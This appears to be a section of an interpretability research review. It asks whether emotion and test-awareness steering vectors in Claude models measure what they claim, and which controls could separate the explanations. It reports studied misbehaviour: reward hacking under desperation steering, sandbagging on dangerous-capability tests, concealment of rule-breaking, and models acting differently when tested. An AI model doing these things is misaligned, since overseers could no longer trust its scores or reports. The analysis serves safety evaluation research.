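The same problem affects emotion vectors, which Anthropic has also used to study misbehaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Sonnet 4.5 from stories about people feeling them, and Anthropic later applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it reward hack more, meaning it cheated to get a good score instead of doing the task as intended.

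*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that these vectors may stand in for representations of situations. Characters in stories are often desperate because they have run out of options, so a vector for desperation will partly represent having no options left. Steering with this vector might make a model cheat because the model acts as if no honest solution remained, whether or not anything resembling an emotion is involved.

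Peiris notes that the desperation signal in Mythos Preview rose while the model was stuck and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, the signals for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Steering towards paranoia (an emotion) or perfectionism (a personality trait) made the model more careful about destructive actions. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a context where caution is appropriate.

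None of this evidence is decisive. Satisfaction with a wrong proof is unsurprising if the model judged the proof correct. Peiris notes that Sonnet 4.5 showed no visible desperation when the desperation vector made it cheat, but an internal state could affect a model's choices without affecting its tone. The two accounts also often predict the same behaviour, because an internal state that arises when options run out and leads to extreme measures is close to what researchers mean by a functional emotion.

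Peiris proposes telling them apart by measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed its rule-breaking. Anthropic analysed those episodes with autoencoder features and verbal descriptions of activations, but did not report emotion measurements. If the features for concealment were active while the emotion vectors were not, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. But that result would not show that the desperation vector is a proxy in the cases where it does affect behaviour. Stories about calm people with no options and desperate people with many options would test this more directly.

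There appears to be no published reply to Peiris. Sofroniew and colleagues had already acknowledged that details of the settings used to elicit an emotion may partly confound their vectors. In both disputes, steering shows that something in the vector affects behaviour, but not that the vector's name correctly describes it.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The published tests include some of the controls needed to distinguish a changed belief from a side effect.

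| Model | Control vectors | Check for impairment | Target vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Ten random autoencoder features | Garbled transcripts excluded | Ten features and four prompt contrasts |
| Opus 4.6 | Unrelated sentence pairs | Accuracy on two biology tasks | Four prompt contrasts |
| Opus 4.8 | Unrelated sentence pairs | Ratings of output quality | Three prompt contrasts |
| GLM-5 | Unrelated sentence pairs | Mathematics and tool use | Several prompt contrasts |

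Only the Opus 4.6 card reports accuracy on separate questions at the same steering strength. Steering had no significant effect on accuracy in either of the biology tasks, which covered laboratory protocols and gene cloning. Anthropic was looking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Accuracy should have risen if suppressing awareness stopped the model from sandbagging, and fallen if steering impaired the model. The lack of change is evidence against a large effect of either kind, although the two could have cancelled out. It is weak evidence about longer tasks.

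The quality ratings for Opus 4.8 showed damage that such an exam might miss. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the judges were mostly models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may overlook the same flaws it does. One control vector degraded the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of the quality comparison. A control that does far more damage than the target vector can't show how much misbehaviour ordinary impairment would cause.

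Researchers could use unrelated control vectors that have the same length as the steering vector and lower the model's accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios without steering and in 8% when steering suppresses its awareness of being tested. If the control vectors raise misbehaviour to 5%, impairment could account for about half of the six-point increase. The other half could come from the model's changed belief about being tested or from something else in the steering vector.

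The number of controls also matters, because unrelated vectors can differ so much in their effects. If a target vector were no different in kind from three controls, it would still have the largest effect a quarter of the time. With 19 controls, this would happen one time in 20.

Researchers need several target vectors, built in different ways, to separate the model's belief that it is being tested from the other content in a vector. The Sonnet 4.5 vectors came from both autoencoder features and prompts, but their effects on misbehaviour differed widely. In Opus 4.6, only one of the four vectors had a clear effect, and two of the others were not independent because they came from the same set of system prompts. Even vectors from different sources might all contain suspicion as well as test awareness. Prompts that pair suspicious-looking real requests with realistic tests could help separate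 the two.

The method can also be tested on a model already known to behave differently in tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment, even during a test, so steering can reveal a hidden difference when one exists. Measuring how often it suggests a difference where none exists would still require running the same test on a model trained to behave identically in both settings.

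Changing the prompt can also reduce test awareness without steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that deleting instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. A new prompt can change behaviour in ways unrelated to test awareness, but it would not have the same side effects as a steering vector. If a model misbehaved in the same way under both methods, impairment from steering would be a less likely cause.
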